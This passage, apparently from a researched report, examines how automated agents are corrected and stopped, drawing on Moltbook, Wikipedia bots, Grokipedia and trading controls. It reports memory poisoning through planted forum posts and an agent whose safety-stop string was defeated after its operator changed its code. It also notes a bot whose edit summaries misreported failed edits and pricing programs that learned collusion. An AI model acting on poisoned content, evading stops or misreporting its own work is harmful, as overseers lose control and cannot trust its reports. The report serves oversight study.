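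In one version of the test, the researchers sent the agents directly to the planted post. In another, the planted post was one of 20 in a feed.

| Request to save notes | Saved the claim: sent to the post | Acted on it later: sent to the post | Saved the claim: 1 post in 20 | Acted on it later: 1 post in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
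| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Request to review the whole session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The second version is closer to ordinary browsing, and its results are much less alarming. They are also noisy, since the percentages imply only 45 trials in each row. The 17.8 percent in the bottom row is eight cases, and access to web search reduced it to 11.1 percent.

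The researchers didn't test deletion. But the agents did the final task in a new session, without going back to the forum, so deleting the post after they had saved the claim wouldn't have changed what they did. If a moderator removes a false recommendation from Moltbook, it can remain in the notes of hundreds of agents, on computers that the operator can't reach.

None of the planted posts contained hidden commands, so a filter for prompt injection could easily miss them. In a separate test without a save step, the agents were most likely to believe a claim when all the comments under it agreed. Agreement mattered more than whether a moderator had written the post. An attacker with several accounts can produce that agreement with little effort, and removing the comments later has the same limitation as removing the post.

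These results come from one model and a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. A later update removed some routine heartbeat messages from the session record, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that the basic risk remains as long as background reading and the owner's conversation share a session. They suggest, but haven't tested, separating the two, showing owners what the agent has read, and recording a source with every saved note.

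Recording the source of each note seems especially useful for correction, because an operator could then publish a list of removed posts and agents could delete the notes that came from them. Without sources, an agent would have to recognize a false claim from its content, which it failed to do when it saved the note.

### One file for every agent

The instruction file's reach also makes it dangerous because, as Willison warned, an intruder could use the file to change what agents do. Moltbook took just over three hours to close the hole in its database. If an intruder had altered the instruction file for that long, an agent that checked the file every 30 minutes would have fetched the altered version about six times.

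Even without an intruder, a mistake in the file would within the same half hour reach every agent that follows it, leaving few unaffected agents for comparison. Releasing an edit to a small group of agents first would limit the damage.

Owners can protect their agents from a malicious edit to Moltbook's checklist by keeping their own copy, but those agents will also miss urgent corrections. *Behavioral Determinants* kept its own copy for a different reason, to make sure that all 13 of its agents followed identical steps. A digital signature would be a better compromise, because an agent could keep accepting edits and reject any that Moltbook's operator hadn't signed. It wouldn't protect the agent from the operator's own mistakes.

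### What owners can change, and what they answer for

An owner can change an agent's personality, its language model and its operating rules. *Behavioral Determinants* tested all three with 13 agents on Moltbook in spring 2026. Each agent ran for a week, in about 400 sessions. One had the default settings, and each of the others differed from it in one respect.

Personality had the largest effect on style. An agent told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment and one told to explain things averaged 261, compared with 92 for the default agent. An agent designed to argue used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the default. Changing the model produced average lengths of 96 to 216 words.

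The operating rules made less difference. Two agents could act freely, and two had to check every action for accuracy and safety first, but all four averaged between 66 and 93 words. The study didn't measure whether the checks prevented harmful or false posts. It also had only one agent for each setting, so the smaller differences are hard to distinguish from chance.

The memory experiments provide better evidence that personality affects safety. In the test without a save step, when a moderator had written the false post and every comment supported it, a "bold" agent acted on the claim in 61.1 percent of trials and a "skeptical" one in 16.7 percent. Owners may prefer an agent that is cheerful and eager to help, but the cheerful one did nearly as badly as the bold one. Making an agent skeptical is an easy precaution that takes a few lines in a settings file, though it doesn't remove the risk.

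Moltbook's terms now make owners fully responsible for what their agents do, so owners have a strong reason to care which corrections work. According to AINews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*, this responsibility extends to omissions, so an owner could apparently be at fault for failing to stop an agent as well as for misdirecting it.

This responsibility covers more than most owners know about. OpenClaw doesn't show heartbeat activity in the chat window by default, and an agent may be following a checklist that Meta wrote. The terms are an agreement between Meta and its users, so they don't settle what a court would decide about harm to someone else. They are likely to work best on owners who have given their real identity and have something to lose. Meta would first have to identify owners who haven't given theirs.

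### Stopping agents that run somewhere else

A company that runs agents on its own computers can stop them by ending the programs or switching off the machines, without anyone else's cooperation.

Moltbook's operator has nothing comparable, because the agents run on their owners' machines. The operator could add an order to stop to the instruction file, but agents might take half an hour to fetch it, and those with private checklists would never see it. Shutting down the site would end the posting at once, but the agents would still have access to their owners' email and files and could continue anything they had started elsewhere. They could also no longer fetch the instruction file, so the operator would lose its quickest way of sending them instructions.

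Each owner can stop their own agents, but a group of agents is easier to halt when one party hosts them all. The 13 agents in *Behavioral Determinants* ran on a single rented server, so the researchers could have stopped them all by switching it off.

The companies that supply the language models also have some of this power, because most owners probably reach a model over the internet and the supplier can refuse further requests. How many agents any one company could stop this way is uncertain, because only 1.5 percent of Moltbook's agents name their model in their profiles. Of those, 89 percent name Claude, but they may not be typical. An agent that uses an open-weight model on its owner's computer doesn't need a supplier and would keep running until the owner turned it off.

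## What do wikis run by bots show about correcting machine editors?

Wikipedia's first bot appeared in 2002, so its volunteers have more than twenty years' experience of correcting programs that run on other people's computers. Like Moltbook's operator, they usually can't switch such a program off. They can block its account, and they can undo its edits because Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its pages. On Grokipedia, readers can only suggest a change and wait for the language model Grok to accept it. Both encyclopedias have had a machine editor stop working, with very different consequences.

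### How Wikipedia controls its bots

A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits pages without a person deciding on each change. English Wikipedia's bot policy, as worded in May 2024, sets strict conditions because bots can edit much faster than people and each of their edits gets less scrutiny. Other language editions have their own rules.

Wikipedia requires operators to run a bot from a separate account whose name shows it is automated, usually by ending in "Bot". The account's page must identify the operator's own account, and the operator is responsible for repairing any damage the bot does. Editors can use pseudonyms, so this may not reveal the operator's legal name, but it gives other editors someone to question.

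Before a bot starts work, its operator publicly requests approval, describing exactly what the bot will do and showing that other editors want the task done. A committee of volunteers, the Bot Approvals Group, usually allows a short trial first, and the operator checks the results. Approval covers only the stated task, and a completely new task usually needs another request.

A bot normally makes no more than 20 edits a minute unless the committee explicitly allows more. At that rate, one bot could make 28,800 edits a day, almost as many as the daily posts from all of Moltbook's agents in late February. Wikipedia therefore accepts a lot of bot activity, but people agree in advance on what each bot will do.

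The policy generally doesn't let unsupervised bots make changes that depend on context, even spelling corrections, because they would make too many mistakes. It allows exceptions, such as undoing vandalism, if the community has accepted the bot's error rate.

Many bots have a stop button that other editors can use. If there isn't one, or the matter is urgent, any administrator can block the bot's account. Editors can also ask the committee that approved a bot's task to reexamine it and withdraw approval.

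### The ban on AI-written articles

Separate rules cover text from language models. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, editors of the English Wikipedia accepted a ban on 20 March 2026 on using these models to generate or rewrite article content. The previous rule, adopted in November 2025, covered only new articles written from scratch. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and most supported the change.

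Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the two exceptions to the ban. Editors may use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia. The German edition had adopted a similar ban in February with the support of almost two-thirds of voters, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

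Enforcing the ban is difficult because some people write like language models. Under English Wikipedia's guideline, editors should not reject text for its style alone, so they still have to check whether the content follows Wikipedia's other rules.

Editors used these controls on an agent two weeks before the ban. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent wrote several new articles in early March. Volunteers recognized the writing as AI-generated, and the agent then disclosed that it used Claude and ran on OpenClaw, the program that most Moltbook agents use. One editor posted a string of characters meant to trigger a safety stop in Claude, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor blocked its account.

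Blocked users can usually still write on their own discussion page. Days later, the agent returned there to answer a question, and the string no longer worked. One editor found evidence that the agent's operator had since changed its code. The agent then complained about the editors' conduct and lost access to that page as well. It later described the dispute on Moltbook.

This case shows that the approval system works best when operators cooperate. TomWikiAssist edited at roughly a person's pace, so a speed limit wouldn't have exposed it. The agent also named someone as its operator, but an agent can give a false name. A second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Editors could still block both accounts once they noticed them.

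### When ClueBot NG stopped working

ClueBot NG is an approved bot that finds vandalism on the English Wikipedia and reverts it by restoring an earlier version of the page. The German website reframe[Tech] compares the bot to an email spam filter because it learns from edits that people have labeled as vandalism or acceptable.

ClueBot NG, a bot that reverts vandalism on the English Wikipedia, went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days to weeks each time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages as natural experiments. While the bot was down, the average time between an edit and its reversal almost doubled. People and other programs reverted a smaller share of edits during the outages, but eventually reverted the ones they had missed.

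The bot's outages provide stronger evidence of cause and effect than most of the changes in activity on Moltbook. A temporary rise in vandalism might explain one period of slow correction, but it would have had to coincide with several outages to explain the overall result. The study therefore supports the conclusion that the bot made correction considerably faster, though Wikipedia could still correct vandalism without it.

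The second conclusion may not hold for a much longer outage. As reframe[Tech] points out, filling in for the bot takes considerable human effort, and volunteers would rather write articles. They might not keep it up for a year.

### Do Wikipedia's bots fight each other?

Many bots edit the same pages, so one could repeatedly undo another's work. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, looked for such conflicts in edits to 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over the decade, while the comparable average for people was 3. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years. The researchers blamed the lack of a formal way for bot owners to coordinate.

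The two averages make bots look far more prone to reverting edits than they were, because bots also make many more edits. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's.

A revert also isn't always a disagreement. Suppose editors rename the article on Japan–United States relations and later change the name back. Pages with alternative titles redirect readers to the article, so a bot has to update them after each change. If a different bot makes the second update, it restores exactly the text the first bot replaced. A researcher counting reverts would record a conflict, although both bots did the same job correctly.

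Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, collected 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven language editions of Wikipedia up to the end of 2016. Half of these came more than 62 days after the original edit, and in 93.9 percent of cases the other bot never reverted back.

They then read the history of selected cases, including what the bots' developers had written about them. They used this to write more than 60 rules that classified the remaining reverts by the short summaries bots leave with their edits, and checked random samples of the results. Updates to forwarding pages and to links between language editions accounted for 95.8 percent of the reverts.

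Geiger and Halfaker conclude that at most 4 percent of the reverts were real conflicts, and that the true share was probably about 0.5 percent. The second figure seems slightly too low because it counts only reverts that happened within 180 days and between bots that reverted each other more than once on the same page. These conditions exclude about half of the roughly 3,400 reverts, or 0.6 percent of the total, that the researchers had already identified as part of conflicts in the English edition alone. Even so, the great majority of reverts were routine maintenance.

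The two studies differ less on the facts than their titles suggest. Tsvetkova and colleagues also found most of the reverts involved links between languages. They believed the conflict had ended after 2013, when Wikipedia began storing those links in a central database called Wikidata.

That change produced the most extreme example of apparent conflict. In March 2013, a program called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days. Its operator, Adam Shoreland, had asked permission to remove old links that Wikidata had made unnecessary, and the committee had approved the request within two days. Someone who counted the reverts without reading the request would think the bot was out of control, when it was doing what people had agreed to.

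### Mistakes that a public record doesn't prevent

Some of the conflicts were real. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in an unnecessarily long form. FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. The two bots reverted each other 41 times on the same page between April 2010 and October 2012. Every edit was in Wikipedia's public record, but it took more than two years for anyone to notice the conflict. Mathbot's developer fixed the problem after someone raised it.

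A more harmful conflict ended within days. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references with dead links instead of adding archived copies of the web pages. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, CyberBot II deleted the text again, and the two made 396 reverts across 15 pages. After several editors complained, CyberBot II's developer switched it off, fixed the bug, restarted it and published a short explanation.

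While CyberBot II was deleting references, its edit summaries still read "Rescuing 1 sources" because the bot produced this text whether or not the edit had worked. A person who read only the summaries would have missed the fault, but Wikipedia also let readers compare the page before and after each edit. An AI agent's account of its own actions needs the same kind of check, for example against a record of the commands it ran.

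Geiger and Halfaker have some stake in this dispute. Both have long been Wikipedia volunteers, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. Their experience also helped them interpret records that outsiders had misread, and they published their data and code so others could check the results.

### Millions of articles and few editors

A complete page history is useful only if enough people read it. The Swedish academic Sverker Johansson created Lsjbot, a program that writes short articles, mostly about species and places, by inserting facts from databases into prepared sentences. By 2013 it had written a million articles across several language editions of Wikipedia, and it later wrote most of the roughly six million articles in the Cebuano edition.

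Cebuano is a Philippine language with millions of speakers, but its Wikipedia has only a small group of regular editors. Reading its six million articles at 30 seconds each would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. Checking the facts would take much longer. A random sample could show how common mistakes are, but somebody would still have to find and fix them.

How much work a correction takes depends on where the mistake came from. If Lsjbot used a wrong word in a standard sentence, thousands of articles would contain the same mistake, and another bot could correct them all. If the source database gave the wrong location for one village, a person would need to know the area or find a better source to correct it. Reversing Lsjbot's edits wouldn't help much, because that would remove the whole article along with the error.

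Cebuano is an extreme case, but earlier research cited by Tsvetkova and colleagues found that bots also made more than half of all edits in other small and endangered languages, and sometimes nearly all of them. But most of those edits only added links, which need less checking than new articles.

The English Wikipedia tries to avoid this problem by requiring approval for bulk page creation, which limits how quickly unchecked articles can accumulate. The policy sets no exact threshold, but it mentions a suggestion of "anything more than 25 or 50", which met no opposition. It also suggests creating articles in small batches, or keeping them in a separate area until human editors have reviewed each one. The operator of any machine-written site could similarly let output grow only as fast as people can check a reasonable share of it.

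### How Grok edits its own encyclopedia

Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and by August 2026 its home page listed more than six million. Like Lsjbot, Grok can write far more than a small group of people can check, but it isn't limited to prepared sentences. It often starts from a Wikipedia article, which the license permits, and adds material from elsewhere on the web.

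Readers propose a change by highlighting a passage, and each article has a public log of suggestions and decisions. Grok can also propose changes. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University reported in CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) that Grok's suggestions had overtaken people's and made up more than three-quarters of the total.

Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of people's suggestions. If these rates applied throughout, Grok both proposed and approved roughly three out of four accepted changes. The person whose article was changing might have had no part in the process.

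Grok rejected a third of its own suggestions, but this doesn't show that the review worked, because the Tow Center's figures don't measure whether the changes were correct. A model that reviews its own edits may also miss the same mistake twice.

Some of Grok's decisions looked like ordinary editorial judgment. For example, it proposed adding a politician's refusal of a television interview to her article, then rejected the addition as too minor. Other suggestions were wrong. On 31 January 2026, Grok proposed adding to Elon Musk's article that the Jeffrey Epstein files had never mentioned him, although files released the day before had mentioned him several times. CJR doesn't report whether Grok approved that suggestion, so the example shows a bad proposal but not necessarily a failed review.

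For *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), the journalist Bill Adair checked Grokipedia's article about himself. It had 5,600 words and 32 errors, although it was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Wikipedia's article about him had 700 words and no errors. At Grokipedia's rate of one error per 175 words, a 700-word article would have had about four, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. A second Grokipedia article had mixed up his life with that of a baseball player of the same name.

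Adair knew the subject unusually well, and his test shows that an article with many mistakes can pass Grok's review, though one person's biography can't establish an error rate for six million articles. He also thinks Grokipedia often finds useful details that Wikipedia lacks, and suggests that Wikipedia's editors could use AI for that kind of research.

### The halt in April 2026

Grokipedia's review process stopped for about five months in 2026. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) describe discovering this when they noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. In the site's first few months, a typical suggestion had received a decision in about three minutes.

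They first considered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects. To test this, they proposed adding SpaceX's recent sale of shares to the public, which was well documented and easy to confirm. Grok made no decision on their suggestion or on similar ones from other readers.

DiResta and Robertson then looked for the site's most popular pages, where they thought any remaining activity would be easiest to find. Grokipedia has no public ranking, but its search box brings up frequently viewed pages. They entered the 10,000 most common words in article titles and collected more than 300,000 pages. Of these, 34,519 had suggested edits, 225,496 in total. No decision on these edits was dated after late April.

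Grok might still have been changing articles without logging it, so the researchers compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April. The main text hadn't changed on any of them. If those pages were a random sample, fewer than about 0.6 percent of all pages would have changed. The sample probably wasn't random, because web archives save popular pages more often, but those pages would also be the most likely to change.

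In August, 13,002 suggestions in the sample were waiting for a decision. That total is hard to reconcile with the researchers' reported average of 216 new suggestions a week after April, which would add up to only about 3,200 by early August. The other 10,000 or so may have been waiting since before the halt, or the weekly average may exclude some suggestions. The backlog for the whole site could be larger, because the sample excluded most of its pages.

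DiResta and Robertson doubt that spam overwhelmed the system, because 97 percent of the suggestions were labeled as updating information. That is weak evidence, since the label describes a type of change and someone could attach it to a false claim. The timing is more convincing, because Grok's own suggestions stopped in stages between March and mid-April, before it stopped deciding on other people's suggestions.

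### Accepted edits that became rejected

The researchers also found that past entries in Grokipedia's log had changed. The Tow Center had saved a copy early in the year, and many suggestions marked as accepted in that copy now appeared as rejected. The likely cause was a mass rewrite of the encyclopedia on 14 March. Each suggestion was attached to a highlighted passage, and the rewrite seems to have broken many of those connections. The log then showed the suggestions as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found".

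In several cases, Grokipedia articles still included changes that were listed as rejected. The log for the article on the actress Prunella Scales, for example, had ten accepted suggestions from the site's first week. Nine of them later appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to have kept their content.

This looks more like a software fault than an attempt to hide anything, but it would mislead anyone who relied on the log. A researcher who calculated Grok's acceptance rate from the live site in August would have got a lower figure than one who used the Tow Center's copy for the same suggestions. Grokipedia's public feed of recent edits had also stopped working by early March. Outsiders could detect the altered decisions only because they had kept their own records.

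### Grokipedia starts again

Reviews resumed in late September. CHIP Online's Turkish report *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) described Grok checking some articles again and processing readers' suggestions. On 1 October, IT之家's Chinese report *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) described a new version of the site with a redesigned page for live edits.

xAI, the company behind Grokipedia (now called SpaceXAI), does not appear to have publicly explained why reviews halted. During the halt, one frequent contributor wrote that someone he identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but couldn't say when reviews would resume. In November, Adair still called the interruption mysterious. It is also unclear how many of the waiting suggestions have received a decision, or whether the company has corrected the old log entries.

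### Automation, records and responsibility

Wikipedia and Grokipedia differ in too many ways for a simple comparison to show the effect of automation. Most of Wikipedia's bots follow fixed rules on narrow tasks, while Grok writes entire articles. Wikipedia is also run by volunteers, and Grokipedia by a company. But some of the differences in how people can correct the two sites don't depend on the technology.

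| | English Wikipedia's bots | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reverse a machine's edit | Other editors, including ordinary readers on most pages | Grok or the company; readers can only suggest a change |
| Public record | Earlier versions of the page, with the account responsible for each edit | Suggestions and decisions, some of which later changed |
| Who answers for the machine | The operator named on the bot's page | The company, with no named person for each decision |
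| Who can stop it | Its operator, any administrator, and often other editors through a stop button | The company |

The two outages show the difference in authority. When ClueBot NG stopped, corrections slowed, but people could still fix articles themselves. When Grok stopped, readers could see that the SpaceX article was out of date but could not update it. The result would have been the same if Grokipedia had relied on a team of human reviewers who all stopped work. A more accurate model wouldn't have solved the problem, which was that only one reviewer could approve changes.

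Adair's biography is evidence about a different problem, the reliability of what Grok writes. Letting readers edit wouldn't make Grok's first drafts more accurate. Readers could correct the errors they found, but six million articles could still contain far more errors than they had time to fix, as on the Cebuano Wikipedia.

Reliable records make both problems easier to find. Wikipedia lets anyone download copies of its database, and Geiger and Halfaker used these to reexamine 16 years of edits. Grokipedia could provide something similar by publishing every version of each article and keeping a permanent record of every decision. If a rewrite broke the link between a suggestion and its passage, the site could add a note to the log and keep the original decision.

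Even a perfect record can't undo every effect of a mistake. DiResta and Robertson point to an analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers. Correcting a Grokipedia article doesn't change the answers people have already read, just as removing a Moltbook post doesn't remove it from an agent's saved notes.

Naming a responsible person helped most when that person could also act. CyberBot II's developer could stop the bot, find the bug and explain it, while the employee who reportedly replied to Grokipedia's contributor couldn't say when reviews would restart. Moltbook links verified agents to their owners' X accounts but has no equivalent of the stated task that Wikipedia bots have. If each owner had to publish what their agent was for, readers could more easily tell when it was doing something else, and the platform's operator would have a clearer reason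 to suspend it.

Wikipedia's rules for bots with administrator powers are even more relevant to agents that moderate. Such a bot can perform actions that ordinary editors can't, so its operator must be an administrator. The operator must also let other administrators inspect the code on request, monitor the bot closely during trials and after updates, and shut it down at the first sign of a fault. If the operator loses administrator powers for misconduct, the bot loses them too. Under similar rules, Clawd Clawderberg could still have deleted spam on Moltbook without asking Schlicht each time, but other people could have inspected its instructions and checked its removals.

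## What do automated markets show about stopping machine crowds?

Wikipedia's speed limit for bots gives people time to notice a fault and block the account. But trading programs can send thousands of orders a second, so US regulators and exchanges rely partly on controls that stop trading automatically, before anyone has worked out what went wrong. Two failures, in 2010 and 2012, shaped many of those controls.

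### The Flash Crash and the five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The official account, published that September, is *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares.

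Prices were already falling when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. in New York. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company's program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how fast the contracts sold.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them, often to each other. This raised trading volume without bringing in new long-term buyers, and the higher volume made the fund's program sell faster. If volume rose from 20,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute, for example, the program's sales target would rise from 1,800 to 3,600.

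The E-mini fell more than 5 percent in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in it for five seconds. The software does this when a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level, would push the price too far at once. Trading resumed at a slightly higher price, 1,056.75, and the price reached 1,097 within three minutes.

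No trading pause for shares applied on every exchange. Many automated traders had withdrawn, and some orders met placeholder quotes as low as one cent or as high as $100,000. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below earlier levels.

The pause probably helped the futures market, although one event can't show what would have happened without it. An advisory committee to the two regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

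The high-frequency traders' programs didn't malfunction. *The Flash Crash*, a study by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, identified 16 high-frequency traders among the 15,422 accounts trading the main E-mini contract that day. It found that they traded much as they had on the three previous days and didn't cause the crash. An inspector who examined each program on its own might have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from how the programs reacted to each other.

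The official 2010 report was also incomplete. It didn't mention Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom US authorities charged in 2015 and accused of contributing to the crash with fake sell orders.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker involved in about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, at a rate of about $10 million a minute.

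Knight had just installed new code on its order router, a system that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router ran on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a signal meant for the new code switched it on. The old code was supposed to stop when it had completed a customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disabled its count of completed shares. It kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

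Knight had a warning before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 automated emails that named the router and the old code. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff at Knight noticed the trades building up when the market opened at 9:30. The trades appeared in an account with a $2 million limit, and the firm's unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. But the monitoring screen didn't show the limits, fell behind during heavy trading, and wasn't connected to anything that could block an order.

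Technicians then looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running the old code too. Staff did not need to know the cause to disconnect the router, but Knight had no procedure for when to do that.

The SEC rule that Knight broke had been in force since July 2011. It required brokers to use automated checks that block mistaken orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Knight reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but it never considered what would happen if the router itself failed. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it could have caught the fault.

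### The controls on US stock trading

| Control | What it measures | Who or what can trigger it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price band | A share's price against its average over the previous five minutes | Software enforces the band; the share's main exchange declares a pause | Blocks trades outside the band; pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the limit |
| Market-wide halt | The fall in the S&P 500 since the previous day's close | The exchanges, automatically | Usually a 15-minute pause at 7 and 13 percent; closes the market for the day at 20 percent |
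| Check before an order | The order's price and size, duplicate orders, and the total exposure of the customer and the broker | The broker's software | Blocks the order |
| Kill switch | Often nothing, because a person decides; some versions use a preset exposure limit | The trading firm, its broker or the exchange | Cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones |
| Audit trail | Each order from its creation to its completion or cancellation | Nobody; regulators read it afterward | Doesn't stop anything |

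The Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan sets the price bands. For most large companies' shares, the limits are 5 percent above and below the five-minute average price, so a share averaging $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest asking price drops to $23.75, trading in the share pauses unless buyers take the offers at that price or sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds. The pause lasts five minutes and can be extended to ten. The 15-second window avoids a pause when the price touches the limit only briefly.

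A band based on a recent average can fail to stop a steady decline. A share that loses 0.5 percent a minute falls by about 26 percent in an hour but is never more than about 3 percent below its five-minute average. Market-wide halts use a fixed reference, the previous day's close, so they can stop a slow fall in the market as a whole. The levels in the table come from a broker's guide, *Limit up/limit down (LULD)*.

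Price limits would also not have reliably stopped Knight's error. Knight's trading contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent in 75 of the 154 affected shares, and a move of that size spread over 45 minutes might never cross a price band. A limit on the firm's total position would have worked in every share, because the position was growing whether or not the price moved.

Kill switches address the problem Knight's technicians faced. European Union rules in effect since 2018 require algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel all their waiting orders immediately. Somebody still has to decide to use the switch, unless the firm connects it to an automatic limit.

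The audit trail exists for investigation. The SEC says the trail was meant to give regulators timely access to comprehensive trading data. The company that runs it regards it as a historical record, not a real-time system, according to Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026*. FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves CAT NMS Plan Amendments to Reduce Costs* explains that the trail identifies customers by anonymized codes. Investigators can therefore follow a customer's orders without a public list of names. A forum could give each agent owner a similar code.

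Control of the trail is in dispute. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports a November proposal for the SEC to take over the trail from 29 exchanges and associations.

Regulators also have to decide how wide price limits should be when few people are trading. US exchanges planned to begin overnight trading late on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026) reports that the New York Stock Exchange's session will have 20 percent limits.

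The exchanges' proposal, in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), also sets a minimum distance of $3 for shares that close at $1 or more, so a $10 share could move 30 percent in either direction. The exchanges concede that limits may stop prices from reflecting real news, but think the protection against mistaken trades is worth it.

### How pricing programs can avoid competing

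Circuit breakers respond to sudden changes, so they don't help when a group of programs settles into steady behavior that harms other people, as pricing programs can.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated competing sellers that used a simple learning method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each possible price, given the prices that all the sellers charged in the last round. After each round, it updates the entry for the price it chose:

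new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

α controls how quickly the program learns, and δ is the weight it gives to future profit. The program tries prices at random early on, then increasingly chooses the one with the highest estimate. Its instructions contain nothing about cooperating with the other seller.

The researchers measured the results as

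profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the sellers earn as much as a monopolist would. The value was typically 0.7 to 0.9 with two programs and lower, but still above 0.5, with four.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high level. The programs had learned this response without exchanging messages, and it made undercutting unprofitable because the program that cut its price first lost more than it gained.

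Learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change every five minutes, 500,000 rounds would take almost five years, although a company could train its program in a simulation first. Changing costs and new competitors also make the pattern harder to learn in real markets.

Language models can reach prices above the competitive level much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two sellers based on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each received past prices, its own notes and instructions to seek long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level, and they rose further under one set of instructions than under another that reminded the model that lower prices usually sell more. Both sets looked harmless, so a regulator who read only the instructions could easily miss the difference in their effects.

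The sellers never sent any messages, so reading messages wouldn't help. They did write in their notes about avoiding price wars, but a seller can worry about a price war without agreeing to anything. Under US law, price-fixing generally requires an agreement, and companies may match each other's prices if each decides independently.

Regulators can instead look at behavior, such as whether prices vary unusually little or stay high when costs fall, and how sellers react when one of them cuts its price. With access to the programs, they can repeat Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut. They can also check whether competitors share private data through the same software, which was central to the US Justice Department's 2024 case against RealPage, a company that recommends apartment rents. Unusual prices alone don't prove illegal conduct, since strong demand can also keep them high.

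The same approach could help on a forum. Agents that always upvote each other may have made no agreement for an overseer to find. The operator could hide the vote counts on a random set of posts and check whether the agents still upvote each other there. If they don't, they were probably following the counts.

### Speed and reputation in agent markets

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) is a simulated market where language-model agents act for both customers and businesses. Customers' agents search for services such as restaurant meals, receive offers and choose one. All the models tested tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

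Businesses in such a market would do better to invest in speed than in quality. The models are a generation or more old, so the size of the effect may have changed. A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by collecting offers for a few seconds before showing them in random order. Agents might still choose the first offer on the list, but no business could get that place by replying sooner.

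Customers could also look at a seller's reputation, if the ratings were genuine. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ERC-8004 records on three blockchains from the standard's launch in January to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
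|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
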